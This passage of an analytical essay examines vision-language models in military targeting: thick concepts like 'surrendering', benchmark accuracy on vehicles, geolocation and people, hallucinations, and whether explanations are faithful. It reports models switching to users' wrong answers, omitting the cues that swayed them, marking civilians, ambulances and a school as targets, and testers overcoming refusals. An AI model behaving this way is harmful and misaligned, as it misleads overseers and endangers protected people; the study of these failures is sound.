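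In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated perception from reasoning during training, teaching a model perception first, then reasoning about text, then reasoning about images. The model scored about 1.5 percentage points higher on visual maths than one trained on all the material at once, and its written reasoning was 21 per cent shorter. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the staged training also updated the image encoder and the mixed training did not.

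A written report between two models has a drawback, though. *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (2025) argues that many visual tasks are hard to put into words, so spatial detail is lost before the reasoning starts. This happened on a small scale in one battle, when the VLM gave wrong coordinates for two of the ground vehicles. The errors passed directly into the vehicles' orders because the planning model had no image to check.

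The VLM in that system also assesses the scene. Its description includes each vehicle's position and team, the "action pressure" that nearby enemies create, and a "qualitative assessment" of each region. The planning model therefore receives some judgments along with the facts, even though it is separate from the VLM.

### Can the output stay descriptive?

An army could tell a VLM to describe a scene but never recommend an action. Some models follow such limits fairly well. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed eight VLMs cropped photographs of faces and asked questions that cannot be answered from a face, such as whether the person was likely to be a security threat. The correct answer was "cannot tell". Ovis2.5 chose a different answer to these questions 5 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 7 per cent and Llama-3.2-Vision 99 per cent. The tendency to add unsupported judgments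 therefore depends heavily on the model.

A description can also convey judgment through its tone, even if it recommends nothing. *VisBias* (2025) measured the sentiment of the words models used to describe pictures of people. It found the strongest biases in Gemini and Midjourney, mostly directed at Middle Eastern and Black people.

A user's preferred conclusion can also change how a model describes an image. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five models were asked visual questions they had already answered correctly, this time with the user asserting a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 31 to 79 per cent of cases. When the task was reading a clock, the change usually began in the model's account of what the image showed, although the team treats this part of the analysis as exploratory. An officer who types "he's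 armed, isn't he?" may get a description that includes a weapon. That description would not be independent of the officer's view, even though it contained no recommendation.

### Words that describe and judge at once

A VLM that avoids all these faults might report only that a man is "surrendering", "fleeing" or "threatening" a patrol. Each word describes what he is doing, but also gives the patrol a reason to shoot or to hold fire.

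Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "rude" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. "Bad" is thin because it evaluates without describing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term "thick concept" to Bernard Williams, who held that the use of such a concept is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". "Threatening" fits both parts of this account, since whether a man is threatening depends partly on the facts, and a soldier who accepts that he is threatening normally has a reason to act.

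"Surrendering" is a less clear example of a thick concept. Article 36 explains that the law protects a person who "has clearly expressed an intention to surrender". Someone could recognise that intention without caring about the person's life, so the word may be a description to which the law attaches a consequence. "Fleeing" is even less clear, because a retreating soldier generally remains a lawful target and a fleeing civilian never was one. Whether all three are thick concepts in the strict sense is therefore open to dispute. For targeting, it is more useful to ask whether plainer facts could replace the words without loss of meaning.

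Philippa Foot's argument about "rude" suggests that seeing and judging could still be separated. Foot claimed that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must accept that it is rude. Similarly, if a man is aiming a loaded rifle at a patrol, it would be odd to deny that he is threatening it. On this view, the evaluation follows from facts that a machine could supply.

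The usual reply relies on words that carry values many people reject. A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it as "lewd". Similarly, critics of signature strikes can accept every recorded fact about a group of men but refuse to call them "suspicious" in any sense that would help justify killing them. In such cases the word adds something the facts don't settle, so whoever chooses it is making a judgment.

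John McDowell went further, arguing that an outsider who does not understand the evaluative point of a word could not learn to apply it to new cases. People surrender by raising their hands, waving a cloth or walking out of a building unarmed. These acts look nothing alike, but each is a way of telling the enemy to stop shooting because the person has stopped fighting. A detector with a list of known gestures would have no basis for deciding whether a driver who stops and flashes the headlights is surrendering.

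A VLM might deal with that driver correctly, which could look like a counterexample to McDowell. But the model learned the word from people who understood its point, and its success would not give anybody a neutral list of features to replace the word. This also complicates the objection that machines miss the subtle cues of surrender, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) attributes to critics of autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, likewise counts perception among the reasons recognising surrender is hard for robots. Sharper vision would help, but the cue would still have to mean something to the person or machine interpreting it.

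Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, distinguishes seeing a deed that is wrong, which a dog can do, from seeing its wrongness, which Audi thinks humans often do. *Doubts about Moral Perception* offers a different explanation: the observer sees ordinary facts and draws a habitual inference from them, shaped by training and moral beliefs, too quickly to notice. On both accounts, the judgment can feel immediate. This matters for the division of labour because an analyst who says "I could see he was a threat" may be reporting an inference. A VLM's sentence may also contain an inference, with nothing to mark where the description stopped.

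### Confining reports to neutral facts

The obvious remedy is to bar the VLM from using words that imply a judgment. Instead of "the man is surrendering", its output would be "the man's hands are above his head, a rifle lies three metres away and he is walking towards the patrol". A human would then decide whether he is surrendering.

Separating seeing from judging is a good idea for some targets. The commander described by Barkley and colleagues needed to know only whether a tank was working, and a tank is a military objective by nature. Measurements such as "three metres" are also better than phrases such as "out of reach", because an analyst can check them against the image.

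The separation works less well for people, partly because somebody has to choose which facts to report. "He is holding a metal tube and facing the road" and "he is standing outside a workshop with a child" could both be true of one man. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (Hutton, 2023) discusses the claim by Jonna Vance and Preston Werner that human attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant features. If they are right, a good observer is already using judgment before reporting anything. A VLM also selects facts, according to its training and prompt. A fixed checklist would make the selection predictable, but whoever wrote it would have to foresee what will matter, and might leave out the workshop and the child.

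Neutral wording doesn't guarantee a neutral reading of the image either. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports that a sentence telling a model what is normally the case made it follow the image less often. The effect was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the change in the model's expectations would predict. A briefing that mentions snipers could therefore affect whether the VLM reports a "rifle" or a "pole", even though a ban on loaded language would allow both words.

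Some of the legal tests depend on intentions, which neutral facts don't include. A report confined to neutral facts leaves the human to infer those intentions, as the division-of-labour proposals call for. But the human would then be judging from a list that a machine had selected, with less information than the image contains. Giving the human the image as well solves much of this problem, but it also returns to the human some of the perception that the machine was meant to take over.

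### Responsibility

Seeing and judging are still separated by responsibility when a VLM is used, because the legal duties stay with people. Article 36 notes that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not protected. A commander can't meet that duty just by pointing out that the system printed "threatening".

A VLM can make the duty harder to carry out. In *Increasing Complexity* (2023), the Dutch peace organisation PAX observes that operators are more likely to understand what might trigger force when a weapon has a fixed and fairly simple target profile, such as incoming missiles. An operator can know in advance that a fast object on a certain path will set off the weapon. Operators have no comparable rule for predicting which arrangements of limbs, clothing and background will lead a VLM to write "threatening". PAX was writing about autonomous weapons, but an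 officer who receives that word from a decision-support system has a similar problem. To answer for the judgment, the officer needs the image, the facts behind the word and enough time to disagree with it.

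## How accurately do these models read military scenes and the people in them?

An officer who has to question a VLM's reading of a scene needs to know how often such readings are wrong, and about what. Published tests provide reasonable evidence on vehicles, partial evidence on places, and very little on people, although most of the hard legal questions in targeting are about people.

### Vehicles

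*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, January 2025) is one of the earlier tests and is now mostly of historical interest. It tested 13 models on target recognition zero-shot, meaning without training them on the task first. The open-vocabulary detector could find unfamiliar vehicles but often mislabelled them, while the VLMs knew more names but were bad at drawing boxes. The study therefore had the detector, prompted only with the word "vehicle", draw the boxes and a VLM name whatever was in each one.

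These are the scores for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test, when it could answer freely instead of choosing from a list:

| Images | Naming the vehicle directly | Describing it first |
|---|---|---|
| Road scenes, for driver-assistance systems | 58.2% | 59.1% |
| Simulated desert | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| Simulated desert, with rain added | 61.2% | 61.9% |
| Military vehicles at 1,000 m | 67.2% | 68.5% |
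| Military vehicles at 2,000 m | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Military vehicles at 3,000 to 5,000 m | not given | 34.2% |

The 58 per cent comes from a dataset of cars, pedestrians and street signs, many of them in thermal images, so it doesn't measure military performance. On military vehicles, GPT-4o was correct about two times in three at distances up to 2,000 metres and one time in three beyond 3,000 metres.

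Even these figures may overstate the models' accuracy. The models' free answers often didn't match the official labels, so the team matched each type of vehicle to the most frequent answer for it. A model that called most armoured carriers "tanks" would apparently have got credit for that answer.

Asking a model to describe an image before identifying the object in it helped a little on average, but it could also cause serious errors. It led one model to correct "tank" to "armoured personnel carrier" on a thermal image. In the simulated desert, however, GPT-4o mistook a tank in heavy rain for a boat, citing its "curved hull" and "the surrounding water".

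*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for radar images. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radar echoes, and the picture is grainy and distorted enough that a human analyst may need months of training to read it. The team fine-tuned a VLM with about 7 billion parameters, training it further on 3,112 labelled radar images. The model then identified the target in 98.2 per cent of 2,778 test images.

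Ramirez and colleagues saved the model at several points in training, scored each version on the test images and reported the highest score. They warn that a version chosen this way may do worse on new data. The later versions averaged 95.8 per cent. In a second experiment, the model wrote short captions and the researchers didn't select the best-scoring version. It averaged 97.7 per cent over three runs, so the high score in the first experiment wasn't mainly luck.

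It would still be a mistake to read 58 and 98 per cent as progress between 2025 and 2026. One figure describes a general model naming whatever it sees on a road, and the other a specialist choosing among 11 answers it has practised. The radar images also made the job easier in several ways:

- Each image is a small square with the target already in the middle, so the model never had to find anything.
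- The dataset lists a single serial number for each type. The model trained on one particular T-72 tank and then had to recognise the same T-72 from a radar angle two degrees different. A T-72 with different equipment bolted to it might be much harder.
- The answers included a bulldozer and a geometric test shape, which presumably look less like a tank than another tank does.

The model's most common error was to confuse the tracked BMP-2 with the wheeled BTR-70. The images of these two vehicles came from the same site in 1995 and were the only ones the researchers had converted with a separate program. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model partly learned to recognize traces of the file compression, or something about that site, instead of the vehicles.

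Real radar scenes are far larger than the squares in the study by Ramirez and colleagues, which are normally 128 pixels wide. *XLSAR-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about 405 wide radar scenes, uses images that average 7,153 pixels on each side, and notes that operational scenes often exceed 10,000 pixels on their longer side. An average scene in the set covers about as many pixels as 3,100 of the squares. Most of those squares would contain no vehicle, and none of the study's 11 labels means "nothing here". The study didn't test empty ground, but if the model wrongly reported a vehicle in a hypothetical 2 per cent of the empty squares, an analyst would get about 60 false alarms from one scene.

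Fine-tuning also made the captioning model worse at answering questions. When Ramirez and colleagues asked it "Is this vehicle wheeled or tracked?", it nearly always repeated one of its training captions, although the answer was in those captions. One version from the first experiment also hallucinated a nonexistent vehicle, the "D-72", whose name seems to combine the T-72 tank and the D7 bulldozer. The training had turned a model that could discuss an image into something close to an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of labels. An army can probably get 98 per cent accuracy on known vehicles this way, but it may lose the contextual answers that made a VLM attractive.

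Broader tests are appearing, such as *Drone-PUR* (2026), which has 20,051 test samples from drone imagery, including thermal images and sequences. Its 11 tasks range from marking objects to reasoning about a scene. A VLM generated much of the material, which other models and then people checked. This is a practical way to build a large test, but the checkers may miss mistakes that many VLMs share.

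### Places

Inferring something an image doesn't show directly is harder. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested whether models could work out where a photo was taken. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test using 6,000 social-media photos whose locations the company knew, after it removed those with no clues to their location, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no search tools or location data.

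| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Top human players (the best 0.01%) | 151 km | not given |
| Next division of players | 174 km | not given |
| Mid-level players | 1,714 km | not given |

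The human figures come from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street view was taken, and are based on different photos from the ones the models saw. The players could also turn and move through the scene, whereas the models had one still image, so in that respect the comparison favours the humans. Anthropic got similar results when it repeated the test with photos from after the models' training data ended, so the models were probably not just recalling pictures from that data. It is fair to conclude that the best models can now work out where a photo was taken at least as well as nearly any person.

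The median shows only that half the errors were smaller. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median, yet Kimi K3 placed far more photos within a kilometre. Even Mythos Preview was more than a kilometre out on three photos in four. That accuracy would help an intelligence service work out which city someone lives in, but it is too low for aiming at a building. Anthropic says its tests don't closely resemble fixing a position in near-real time on a thinly populated battlefield.

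One photo showed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Mythos 5 located it correctly, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 mistook it for a more famous pub in New Zealand with almost the same name. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5, after some confusion in its written reasoning, answered Melbourne. Both had apparently read the sign correctly but chose the wrong place because the name was more strongly associated with somewhere else.

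This kind of error is worrying in a targeting system because an analyst who checks the sign will find that the model read it correctly. The analysts in Kabul made a similar mistake with the containers in Ahmadi's car. Better models make fewer of these errors, as Mythos 5 did here, but the remaining ones will tend to be in unusual cases, which are common in war.

A correct answer doesn't prove the inference was sound, either. In a companion test, models had to locate Twitter users' homes from a week of posts. At least one model placed 135 of them within a kilometre, but Anthropic judged that 23 of those successes were mostly luck. In those cases, the model had identified the right metropolitan area and named its centre, and the person happened to live nearby.

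### People and protected status

Anthropic also tested whether models could sort people into targets of interest, their close associates and bystanders, but the evidence was text from simulated social-media posts by two fictional protest movements. The best public evidence on how models treat people in images is Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026).

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, published results in November 2026 from testing 14 American and Chinese models on three kinds of task. The company mainly wanted to learn whether the models would agree to help, but their answers also partly show what they would mark as a target.

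The first setting was target identification from drones. Vals AI built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. According to *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026), an account of the study by the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, the testers took almost 200 views of the scene, imitating the cameras of attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones, and asked the models to draw boxes around military targets. Most of the drone images were generated, but some tests used real combat footage.

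Vals AI found that the models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. These are among the people and things that the law protects most clearly. An ambulance is a straightforward case, and so is a soldier with raised hands if the model has detected the hands.

It is hard to derive an error rate from "often". Militarnyi reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses and GPT-6 Astra in 6 per cent, but these figures mainly measure willingness to mark targets, because a box around a medic counts the same as a box around a tank. Vals AI found refusals uncommon and easy to overcome. Once the testers had overcome them, GPT-6 Astra marked targets in 92 per cent of responses, so its 6 per cent was not evidence that it could tell soldiers from civilians. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying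 military targets, study finds* that about half of the models identified targets when simply asked.

In the second setting, a survey of the battlefield, the model only had to report whether people were visible in each image. After every positive report, a simulated strike followed and the model was shown an image of the dead and wounded. Most models continued the survey. In one run that Vals AI illustrates, GPT-6 Astra chose its own route through all 30 locations on the map and received an aftermath image after 20 of its reports.

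The surrounding system treated a report that a human was below as a decision to strike, and nobody asked whether the human was a soldier. The report itself did not mention a threat or a legal category, which is what someone who wants to confine machines to perception would ask for. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have protected civilians in this design, because it would have detected all of them and each detection would have led to a decision to strike.

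### The school in Minab

The third setting used real satellite images from 2024 and 2025 of an area in Minab, Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. A US strike hit the school in February 2026. The models had to mark targets and rank them by priority.

Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of trials, or 22 of the 32 that Vals AI ran, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Three OpenAI models never marked the school when asked plainly, largely because they refused to answer, as with the drones. After the testers overcame these refusals, the models marked it in 28 to 41 per cent of trials.

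How often a model names targets is separate from how well it tells military sites from civilian ones. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране в качестве военных* (2026), an Israeli news report in Russian, says that Claude Opus 4.5 named at least one target on the satellite images in 6 per cent of trials and its successor Opus 5.5 in 92 per cent. If the 69 per cent figure for the school comes from the same trials, Opus 5.5 included the school in about three out of four of the lists it gave, so most of its answers on this site were bad.

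All the trials concern one site, so they can't show how often the models would mark schools in general. Repeating a question 32 times shows how consistently a model makes a given mistake. A school may not be obvious from above. Anyone working only from the picture must infer the building's use from its shape and surroundings, and a military complex next door may well make that inference wrong. A list of local schools might prevent the error more easily than a better model would.

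Vals AI says its study did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices comply with IHL, or how well they would work within US military procedures. According to EconoTimes, the company did not ask the models to decide on strikes, and it considered general-purpose models too slow and too large for live targeting on board a weapon. The study also had no human comparison, so its results don't show whether trained analysts would have marked fewer ambulances in the same images.

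The study still shows that leading models from late 2026 will repeatedly put boxes around protected people when asked for military targets. An army can't assume a model that writes well about the Geneva Conventions will apply them to a picture. Vals AI's published findings don't show whether the models fail to detect a raised hand or detect it and box the person anyway.

### Choosing from a list of targets

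Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, avoided that problem by running 90 simulated crises entirely in text, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all three.

In each simulation, one model played six fictional nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose three actions from a menu of 30, and another prompt was used to summarise the results for the next turn. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. Drinkall set the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East and kept everything else the same.

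| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The range of 16.7 to 66.7 per cent is the share of simulations with at least one civilian strike, not the share of strikes that hit civilians. In each simulation, six nations take three actions in each of 14 turns, making 252 choices. Picking from the menu at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama 3.1, which averaged 3.47, mostly avoided them.

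The civilian strikes came in clusters. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, but only five of its 30 simulations contained any, so those five averaged more than five strikes each. The other two models show nearly the same pattern. Once one nation had bombed a civilian target, it seems that others followed or the same one continued. Drinkall also used similar past attacks to estimate how many deaths each strike on a civilian or dual-use target would cause. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that asks a model for one decision at a time would miss these patterns.

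These were mistakes in choosing a target, not in identifying it, because the menu listed it as a "hospital". Better vision wouldn't have prevented them. Drinkall's result therefore usefully complements the one from Vals AI, although Drinkall's tests involved older models and a very artificial setting.

Several features of the study's design limit what it can show about the law. Half the options on the menu are strikes, which may encourage striking, as Drinkall acknowledges. The simulation always counts a commercial airport as civilian, though in a real war an air force might be flying from it. The scoring includes casualty estimates but not military advantage, so it covers only one side of proportionality. Drinkall also gives no human baseline, and officers sometimes act recklessly in war games too.

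The differences between models are more reliable than the absolute numbers, though the sample is small. Llama 3.1 hit civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini 2.5, but GPT-4o's average was not statistically distinguishable from either. The region of the crisis had no clear effect on civilian strikes. The newer *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 tactical scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. It found that the best closed models consistently outperformed open ones, and that all nine models had severe gaps that earlier tests had missed.

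### Threat, ethnicity and dress

Some tests check whether models see threats that aren't there. In the face-photo test by Khazaie and colleagues, some models guessed at threat instead of answering "cannot tell". On average, the eight VLMs gave a sound answer to 60.0 per cent of the legal questions and 82.2 per cent of the hiring ones. They probably did better on the hiring questions because those more often stated the relevant evidence.

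GPT-5.2 rarely guessed when a face didn't provide enough evidence to answer a question, but only 77.1 per cent of its answers overall were sound. Many of its errors must therefore have come on questions that did provide enough evidence. Such errors would also be dangerous in a targeting system, because a model that answers "cannot tell" about a man who has plainly thrown away his rifle does not protect him.

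Unequal treatment was a smaller problem than unwarranted inference in this test. Llama 3.2 Vision had the largest average gap between groups in the rate of adverse answers, at 6.2 percentage points. Even a small gap can be a large relative difference, however. If a model called 1 per cent of one group threatening and 3 per cent of another, the gap would be only two points, but people in the second group would be called threatening three times as often.

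The dataset divides people into White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Other", so it can't show how models treat people who look Middle Eastern. This gap matters because many recent drone strikes have taken place in the Middle East. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) does include that group. It tested five small models with yes-or-no questions about whether people in pictures had certain positive and negative traits. For people labelled Middle Eastern, every model gave above-average probabilities of "yes" on at least 88 per cent of the negative traits. For people labelled White, that share ranged from 2 to 98 per cent across models.

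That result is very consistent, but it counts only how often the probability was above average, not by how much. A difference too small to change any answer would count the same as a large one. The models were also small and are now old, and none of the questions were about a battlefield.

Dress may matter as much as ethnicity. *StylisticBias* (2026) attributes most of the social bias in vision-language models to a few visual cues. In many wars fighters and civilians wear similar clothes, so a model that treats a scarf or a beard as a sign of threat would misjudge many people. A clean test would show the model the same gesture, made in the same place by people who differ only in clothing or apparent ethnicity. There seems to be no public test of this kind using military video.

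### Judgments without a public test

The same is true of most judgments that determine whether a strike is lawful. Vals AI's drone scenes include surrendering and wounded soldiers, but the study was not designed to measure how accurately the models recognise them. No public test of VLM accuracy on military imagery appears to exist for the judgments below.

| Judgment | What a test would need |
|---|---|
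| Is this person surrendering? | Video of people giving up in different ways, and of people making similar movements while still fighting |
| Is this person too badly hurt to fight? | People lying still for various reasons, with enough footage to show whether they move and a reliable record of their condition |
| Is this civilian directly participating in hostilities? | Scenes that look alike but differ in the person's purpose, with outside evidence of that purpose |
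| Is this building or vehicle in military use now? | Sites whose use changed, with the dates |
| Is there enough doubt to presume that someone is a civilian? | Cases in which the evidence really is inadequate, so that holding back is the right answer |
| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | Estimates of harm and military advantage together, with the decisions of experienced commanders for comparison |

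Surrender is probably the easiest of these to test, because actors or simulated scenes could supply the footage and the test designer would know the right answer. The results would have to report missed surrenders separately, because few people in ordinary combat footage are surrendering, and a model that never detected a surrender could still have very high overall accuracy.

Direct participation in hostilities is harder to test. In a case like the ICRC's two weapons thefts, a test based on images alone would have no correct answer to score against. The designer would have to add intelligence that an army might hold, and the result would then depend partly on how good that intelligence was. Even full information might not be enough to test judgments of proportionality, because competent commanders could disagree about the same strike. A test could measure how closely a model agrees with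 a panel of commanders, which would be useful but wouldn't show whether the model's judgments were correct.

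## Do a model's explanations show why it reached its answer?

An officer who gets only the label "hostile" for a man on a roof can accept or reject it. If the VLM adds "because he is watching the road through binoculars", the officer can look for the binoculars and decide whether they support the label. This is an advantage over an object detector, provided the binoculars influenced the model's answer.

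### Plausible, true and faithful

An explanation of a model's answer is plausible if people find it convincing, true of the scene if the things it describes are there, and faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, warn that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures and biases. Some papers, such as *Journey Before Destination* (2025), also use "faithful" for a description that matches the image, but such a description may have had no effect on the answer.

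Here are three hypothetical explanations for the claim that the man on the roof is a spotter for an ambush:

| Stated reason | What he has | What produced the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He is watching the road through binoculars." | Binoculars and a scarf | The scarf | Plausible and true, but unfaithful |
| "He is talking on a radio." | A water bottle | The bottle, which the model mistook for a radio | Plausible and faithful, but untrue |
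| "He is wearing a scarf like the ones fighters wear." | A scarf | The scarf | True and faithful, but a poor reason |

An officer with a clear image can see that there is no radio, and would probably dismiss the scarf because civilians wear scarves too. The binoculars are harder because they pass every check. Even if they are good evidence that the man is a spotter, it matters that the model relied on something else, because a model that reacts to scarves will also flag people who have a scarf and no binoculars. It may give a plausible reason for each one, and an officer who checks those reasons one at a time won't see that the model is reacting to scarves.

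### Where hallucinations come from

A hallucination is output that states as fact something the input does not support. The annotation guide in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) also counts answers as hallucinations if they are more specific than the image allows. Calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination, but "a street in Paris" is a fair inference if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. By this standard, "he is waiting for the convoy" would often be a hallucination even if it were true.

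Models make some typical errors with overhead images. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a model inventing a swing-like structure, getting the colour of a basketball court wrong and misjudging where a vehicle was. In another example it missed vehicles entering a car park. Omissions like this are especially hard to catch from the text, because every sentence in the explanation may be true.

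One cause is weak perception. *Watch Closely* (2025) notes that image encoders struggle with objects that occupy a small area, as people in drone footage usually do. It also notes that the image makes up a smaller share of the information as the answer gets longer, which would give the words already written more influence over the rest of the answer.

Models also rely on which objects usually appear together. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states were more than 95 per cent accurate at detecting whether an object was in the image, even when the researchers had masked it out. The layer that selects the model's words made poor use of this information, giving absent objects such as a TV or a laptop higher scores when things that often accompany them were in view. *NoLan* (2026) similarly found that LLaVA-1.5's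 image encoder could usually detect which objects were present in cases where the full model hallucinated.

A model trained on many pictures of armed men in camouflage might therefore report a rifle when a man in camouflage has none. *ReactBench* (2026) tests for this kind of error by deleting an object from a photograph and checking whether the model still reports it. The benchmark separates cases where the object is normally attached to something visible from cases where an activity or setting suggests it, and such associations are common on battlefields.

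### Missing and altered images

The most extreme test, in *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), gave leading models 200 questions about images in 20 categories without the images themselves. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details, without indicating that the images were missing, more than 60 per cent of the time. Adding instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

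The invented details included number plates. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image that did not exist, 200 times for each kind, and it named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same bias towards alarming answers carries over to military prompts. If it does, a dropped video feed could produce a threat report.

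Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat the leading VLMs and human radiologists on the held-out test, and some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from those of models that had been given the X-rays. This shows how much the test's wording revealed about the answers.

The models in that study are about a year old, and developers can train away much of the problem. In the earlier blank-image test, newer Qwen3-VL models nearly always refused to describe a black rectangle. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports eliminating the blank-image failure through training, though the training also led to some refusals on valid images. The remaining errors came from real images that were the right kind but not the ones the question was about. In targeting, the equivalent would be a picture of the wrong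 compound, or a picture of the right one taken the day before, which is a more likely accident than a blank screen.

Vision-language models (VLMs) can miscount features in unusual images even when they have the right picture. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of generated images that differed in one countable feature, such as the number of ears on a rabbit. The models averaged 91.6 per cent on the normal versions and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent, although each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which would hide individual mistakes. In about 77 per cent of their errors on altered images, the models gave the normal count, so they were mostly reporting what such things usually look like.

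The models were worse at noticing a missing feature than an extra one. They gave the normal count in 64 to 67 per cent of cases when a feature was missing, against 22 to 36 per cent when there was an extra one. A soldier who has thrown away his rifle is also a familiar figure with a part missing. The rates for rabbits can't safely be applied to soldiers, but the same error would be dangerous because the model would report a rifle the soldier no longer had.

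The usual fixes helped only a little. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy on those images by 4.3 percentage points, and letting four of them reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but Claude Sonnet 5, which scored highest on normal images, was only 47.5 per cent accurate on the altered ones.

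An older paper, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), tested five models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an animal had four legs when the picture showed five. The models got every normal image right but averaged 25 per cent on the altered ones, where random guessing would average 50 per cent.

### Whether the explanation names the cue

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful only if they know what changed the answer. One method is to plant a misleading cue and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions it.

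Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked models which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. Some versions included a written hint, and others included a visual cue such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained with rewards to reason before answering were far more likely than other models to mention the cues that swayed them; the other models almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than written ones, and hardly ever mentioned a box's thickness or an object's position on the left or right.

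The same study examined biases that models had learned in training. When models classified birds as water birds or land birds, their explanations often gave the background as a reason. None gave gender as a reason when judging whether celebrities had blond hair, though many mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models cite a cue as a reason when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, a VLM in a targeting system would be more likely to cite a weapon than a man's apparent ethnicity, and its explanation would leave out the influence a commander most needs to know about.

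Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, found that a model's explanations can become more open while its answers get worse. They took 50 pictures of coloured shapes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had labelled correctly and added marks endorsing a wrong colour. The model chose the wrong colour in 44 cases, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention the marks. Adding a written hint for the same wrong colour raised the errors to 49, but only six of the explanations mentioned neither cue. Scoring the model on candour would therefore have shown a large improvement, even though 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned the written hint and left out the marks.

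Asking the model to give its evidence first and acknowledge any cues did not reliably help. In tests of small models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, this request increased errors in seven of 12 comparisons, left them unchanged in two and reduced them in three. Results for newer commercial models varied widely. GPT-6 Luna followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it followed them in none of 48 questions about recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 shapes and acknowledged them every time.

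Planted hints are artificial, since nobody draws the answer on a battlefield. Menzat and colleagues used a more natural test, in which they erased one object from each picture and measured how far the model's answers moved:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|p_k - p'_k\right|$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ with the original picture and $p'_k$ is its probability after the edit. Suppose a model gives "hostile" 0.7, "civilian" 0.2 and "unclear" 0.1, and removing a metal tube from the man's hands changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The shift is 0.3, so the tube affected the answer a good deal and a faithful explanation should mention it.

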